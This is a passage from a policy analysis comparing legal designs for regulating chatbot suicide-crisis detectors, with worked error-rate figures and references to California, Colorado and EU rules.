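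Another Californian bill, SB 813, relied more heavily on private organisations. Under its 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated them to certify AI systems, and a certificate would have helped the developer defend itself against injury claims. This would have given companies a much stronger reason to seek an audit than New York City's law does. It would also have given them a stronger reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and certifiers would have had to compete for their business. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's designation, but would first have had to discover that its certificates were unreliable. For a crisis detector, someone other than the certifier would have had to look for users in crisis whom the detector had missed.

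## Can the kinds of standard be combined?

Existing laws mix standards, but a legislature could go further and use error rates without making compliance depend on a single pass mark. It could require operators to publish their error rates or record their choice of threshold, combine a low minimum with a duty of care, protect operators that reach a benchmark, or measure error rates for a few years before setting a target.

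The same detector fares very differently under these designs. On the general platform, the detector at point A finds 800 of the 1,000 at-risk conversations and wrongly flags 999 others, while at point B it finds 950 and wrongly flags 9,990. The table assumes that each flag leads to one referral and that the detector does as well on any state test as on the platform.

| Legal design | Point A | Point B |
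|---|---|---|
| Minimum sensitivity of 90% | Fails (80%) | Passes (95%) |
| Minimum predictive value of 40% | Passes (44%) | Fails (9%) |
| Published number of referrals, as in California | 1,799 | 10,940 |
| Published share of correct referrals, as in Colorado's draft | 44% | 9% |
| Both error rates published | Misses 20% of at-risk conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others | Misses 5% and wrongly flags 1% |
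| Floor of 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, plus a duty of care | Passes, but a court could still find it careless | Passes, but a court could still find it careless |
| Safe harbour at 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity | Legal but unprotected | Protected |
| Recorded choice of threshold | Justified if a miss is less than about 60 times as harmful as a false positive | Justified if a miss is more than about 60 times as harmful |
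| Target after two years of measurement | Legal for now | Legal for now |

Neither point would satisfy a law that set both minimums in the first two rows. On the mental-health app, where ten times as many conversations show risk, point B would meet both minimums.

### Publishing error rates without a pass mark

A disclosure clause could read:

> Each year, the operator must publish its system's sensitivity and specificity on live conversations, with 95% confidence intervals, and the estimated prevalence of suicidal ideation. It must calculate these figures by conversation, use the state's definition of suicidal ideation and describe how it drew its sample.

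Under this clause, no legislator has to defend a particular percentage, and parents and journalists can use the published figures to compare products. The figures would also have some legal force, because a state could sue an operator for deception if it published false ones.

Operators may tune their systems to improve whichever figure the public sees. If that figure is the share of correct referrals, an operator at point B can raise it from 9% to 44% by moving to point A, where the system misses four times as many people. California's count of referrals is about six times as high at B as at A, but a reader can't tell whether the higher count reflects more crises found or more false alarms. NetChoice (2026) made this objection to Colorado in July, warning that raw referral counts reward "over-referral or threshold-tuning".

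A careful reader could get more out of Colorado's draft report than the headline share. Multiplying the number of referrals by the share that were correct gives 800 correct referrals at A and 950 at B, so B helps more people. This comparison works only because both points have the same 1,000 at-risk conversations, a number the report would not contain. To judge a detector, an outsider needs all of these:

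| Figure | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | A detector that flags only the most obvious cases looks excellent |
| Specificity | A detector that flags everyone looks perfect |
| Prevalence | Nobody can turn the rates into numbers of people |
| Unit counted | The operator can pick messages, conversations or users, whichever looks best |
| Definition of a case | The operator can leave out passive ideation |
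| Confidence intervals | Readers mistake luck for quality |

The last item matters because live samples contain few true cases. Suppose one operator's detector catches 18 of 20 at-risk conversations and a competitor's catches 16 of 20. The published sensitivities would be 90% (95% confidence interval 68% to 99%) and 80% (56% to 94%). These intervals overlap so much that a newspaper ranking of the two detectors would mostly reflect chance.

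The European Union's AI Act contains a disclosure rule of this kind. The act sets no percentage, but Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and their makers must declare that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could lower the accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people. A chatbot law could usefully require the same reporting by group, since an overall figure can hide poor detection in one language.

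The European duty has not started. An amendment postponed it from August 2026, the original date for most high-risk systems, to December 2027 for uses listed in the act, such as hiring and sorting emergency calls, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary chatbots are in neither group, so ChatGPT or a companion bot would not have to declare how well it detects a crisis. A mental-health app might have to, if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs outside approval.

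The European rule also lets the maker choose the metric. A detector that never flags anyone could honestly declare 99.9% accuracy. A state that copied the rule would need to name the metrics itself.

### What advocates and industry want published

Consumer groups have drafted a bill that would require published metrics but doesn't name them. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would require operators to assess their chatbots for risks every month, using metrics set by the attorney general, and to publish information about them each time. Operators would also be liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care, so a good score would be no defence. By July 2026, legislators had introduced the bill in seven states and a version of it in Congress, but no state had passed it.

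Monthly reporting works better for test-set scores than for estimates from live conversations. At 0.1% prevalence, showing 95% sensitivity in live conversations every month would require reading about 708,000 of them a year.

The groups behind the bill and their industry opponents both favour consistent metrics. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) asked Colorado for reports that are as quantitative and consistent as possible, because companies might otherwise manipulate benchmarks to make their chatbots look safer. NetChoice also wanted metrics standardised where possible, with context and with adjustments for the operator's size and type of service.

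They differ more over secrecy. The consumer groups want the reporting categories public. NetChoice accepts published totals but wants safeguard methods, detection techniques and the results of adversarial tests kept confidential, to protect trade secrets and avoid showing people how to get around the safeguards. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of phrases the detector misses, since a teenager could use it to avoid an alert to a parent. The case for keeping error rates secret is much weaker. Someone who learns that a detector misses 20% of cases doesn't learn which 20%, and a competitor learns little about how the detector works. A law could require publication of the rates, declare that they are not trade secrets, and require that examples of missed phrases go only to the regulator.

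Cost is the harder objection. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law supplied some of the context NetChoice had requested by adding the number of conversations and the share of correct referrals. In September, Crenshaw (2026) complained for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the reporting requirements were extensive, citing referral accuracy as an example. The Chamber also objected that the state's power to demand supporting records within 30 days would create "ongoing audit exposure". Readers learn almost nothing from a bare count of referrals, though it can be produced at almost no cost. The informative figures are expensive because someone has to read conversations to get them.

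### A low floor with a duty of care above it

A second design uses a number only to remove the worst detectors:

> To pass the state's current secret test, the system must flag at least 70% of conversations in which a user explicitly expresses suicidal ideation and leave at least 95% of the others unflagged. Passing does not show that the operator took reasonable care.

A low floor makes luck less important, because most decent detectors are well above it. Suppose the test has 200 at-risk conversations and a detector must flag at least 140 to pass. A detector with a true sensitivity of 80% would fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, and one with a true sensitivity of 60% would pass about once in 500.

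The second sentence of the clause keeps the floor from being the only legal requirement. Federal car-safety law has a similar provision. A manufacturer that meets a safety standard can still face a negligence claim, although the Supreme Court has held that federal standards sometimes override claims that conflict with them.

Operators could still treat the floor as a target. An operator running its detector at point B might raise the threshold until sensitivity was just above 70%, because users complain less when they see fewer banners. It would pass the test, so only the duty of care could prevent this, and few users whose crises go undetected bring a case. Jurors might also treat passing a state test as proof of care, despite the clause.

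The floor is therefore most useful against operators that would otherwise do almost nothing. A company that relied on a short keyword list would probably fail to meet it, and the state could act before anybody was harmed.

### A safe harbour

A safe harbour is a legal protection for those who meet a stated condition. It doesn't make the condition compulsory:

> The law presumes that an operator took reasonable care in detecting suicidal ideation if its current system flagged at least 90% of at-risk conversations and no more than 1% of the others on the state's most recent test.

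"Presumes" means that a family could still win by proving the operator was careless in some way the test did not measure. Full immunity would leave the family with no claim about detection.

Like a numeric target, this design gives operators certainty and reduces the influence of hindsight. It also lets a small company with an unusual product decline the test and defend its choices in court. In the table, it would give the operator a reason to move from A to B.

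Most existing safe harbours reward companies for following procedures. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies sued over a data breach a defence if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots gives companies that file and follow a written safety policy a defence against some claims. NetChoice wants Colorado to prefer safe harbours to prescriptive rules. For the part of Colorado's rules that covers automated decisions, Crenshaw suggested that following the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the federal standards agency, should count as compliance or at least create a presumption of it. The framework sets no required error rates. If a state accepted it for crisis detection, an operator could be protected even if its detector missed half of all cases.

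Colorado's August draft comes close to creating a safe harbour for age estimation, because it accepts methods that meet a named ISO standard. A benchmark for crisis detection would need more frequent revision. For web accessibility, the draft adopts one version of the technical guidelines and excludes later amendments, and the Chamber objected that this could become outdated. Fixing a crisis-detection test in the same way would be worse, because operators could also train their systems on it.

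An operator should keep the protection only if it regularly searches for misses and promptly fixes the faults it finds. Without that condition, an operator could find a fault and ignore it. But if the protection ended whenever a fault was discovered, operators would have a reason not to look.

The safe harbour should also be limited to detection. If it covered "reasonable care in crisis response", it might have protected OpenAI in the Raine case, regardless of what the chatbot then wrote, because the company's software allegedly detected the risk.

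A safe harbour needs someone to certify results, and California is starting to create a profession that could do so. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the bill on private certifiers, and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires a public agency to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law. OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

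### Recording how the operator chose its threshold

A fourth design regulates the decision that fixes the error rates:

> Before release and after each change that could affect detection, the operator must estimate the rates of misses and false positives at three or more thresholds. For each response, it must record the threshold it chose, how harmful it judged a miss to be relative to a false positive, and the name of the person who decided.

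The best threshold varies with the response and the platform, and under this design the state would not need to know each one.

The easiest way to game the procedure is to choose the threshold first and then find a harm ratio that justifies it. Suppose an operator wants point A because it produces fewer banners. If the operator records that a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false positive, total harm is 10,999 units at A and 12,490 at B, which favors A. At 70 times, the totals are 14,999 and 13,490, which favors B. The operator can therefore record 50, because nobody can prove that 50 is wrong and 70 is right.

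Publishing the ratios would make this harder. If most operators recorded a ratio of 100 or more for a hotline banner, an operator that recorded 50 would have to explain why. A state could also set a minimum ratio for each response. That would still put a number in the law, but legislators can more sensibly debate whether a missed crisis is at least 100 times as bad as an unneeded banner than whether sensitivity should be 90%.

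Colorado's draft already takes a similar approach to sexual content and minors. When an operator claims a safeguard was not technically feasible, the department will consider whether the operator has records showing that it tested the safeguard, identified its failures and considered alternatives. The department will also consider whether other companies already use comparable safeguards. NetChoice had itself argued that regulators should judge operators' measures by the operators' testing and internal documentation.

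These records could hurt operators in court, because jurors tend to punish companies that put a figure on lives. A law that requires operators to make the comparison should also state that doing so is not evidence of recklessness. A family could still use the records to show that the operator ignored its own figures.

### Measuring first and setting the target later

The last design delays the number until there is evidence for it:

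> For two years, operators must take the state's test and report their results. Within six months of the second report, the attorney general must set minimum figures for detecting explicit expressions of suicidal ideation or publish reasons for not doing so.

Colorado's staggered timetable could support this. According to FPF, the state's chatbot law took effect on 12 August 2026, operators' main duties begin on 1 January 2027 and annual reporting starts on 1 July 2027. By the middle of 2029, the department could learn from two full years of reports, for 2027 and 2028, and use them to estimate costs. In October, Crenshaw complained that the department had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

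Operators would have a reason to do badly while the state was measuring. Suppose the state planned to base its minimum on the median result, and all ten operators in a market could run at point B. If six of them ran at point A for two years, the median sensitivity would be 80% instead of 95%. The state could prevent this by collecting each detector's risk score for every test conversation as well as its flags, and then calculating every detector's sensitivity at the same false positive rate, whatever threshold the operator had chosen. An operator could still submit a weaker detector than it could build, so the state should look at the best results as well as the median.

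Delay can also become permanent. Regulators have proposed postponing the US braking rule, the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, and the Chamber has asked Colorado for at least another year. The draft clause lets the attorney general decline to set a figure. That is sensible if the measurements turn out to be unreliable, but operators could also lobby for that outcome. A legislature could set a modest default minimum that takes effect if the attorney general does nothing.

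Models will have changed by the time a target is introduced. A figure based on 2027 results might be too easy to meet by 2030, or the state might have switched to a harder test. The attorney general would therefore have to review the figure whenever the test changed.

### Small operators

The cost of measuring sensitivity hardly depends on how many users an operator has. If a clinician earns $60 an hour, reading the 59,000 live conversations needed to show 95% sensitivity costs about $295,000. That is about 3 cents per user for an operator with ten million users, but almost $15 for one with 20,000.

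A small operator might not have enough cases to show that its detector meets a high target, however much it spends. If its users have 30,000 conversations a year, about 30 show risk. Even if clinicians read every conversation and found that the detector had caught every case, the operator could show a sensitivity of at least about 90%, but not 95%.

Crenshaw argued that small businesses might abandon AI tools or leave Colorado if the rules as a whole cost too much, and asked the state to match the reporting requirements to each operator's size. The August draft sorts operators into five tiers, from fewer than 500,000 monthly users to more than ten million, but the tier is only an item in the report, and the smallest operators must provide the same figures as the largest. For age estimation, however, the department will consider an operator's size and financial resources when deciding whether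 a method is commercially reasonable.

Exempting small operators entirely would be a mistake. Companion bots did worse than general-purpose models at referring simulated teenagers in crisis to help, and a small company is more likely than a large one to build such a bot on a cheap model that detects risk poorly. An exemption could therefore remove protection where users most need it. It would also give a large company a reason to split its service among several small companies, unless the law counted their users together.

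A shared test would reduce the cost much more safely. If clinicians spent an hour on each of 500 test conversations, writing the test would cost $30,000 at the same hourly rate, or $150 for each of 200 operators. All operators could take the test, but only those above a certain size would also have to sample live conversations. The state would know less about how small operators perform in ordinary use, but it could still send their chatbots test messages and investigate complaints.

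Small operators would also benefit if states agreed on what to count. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August and warned that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance. If Colorado counted conversations and another state counted users, an operator would have to draw two samples. If the two states also defined passive ideation differently, clinicians would have to label the same conversations twice. A large company could afford this, but a small one might have to pay for the second set of labels with money it could have spent on a better detector.
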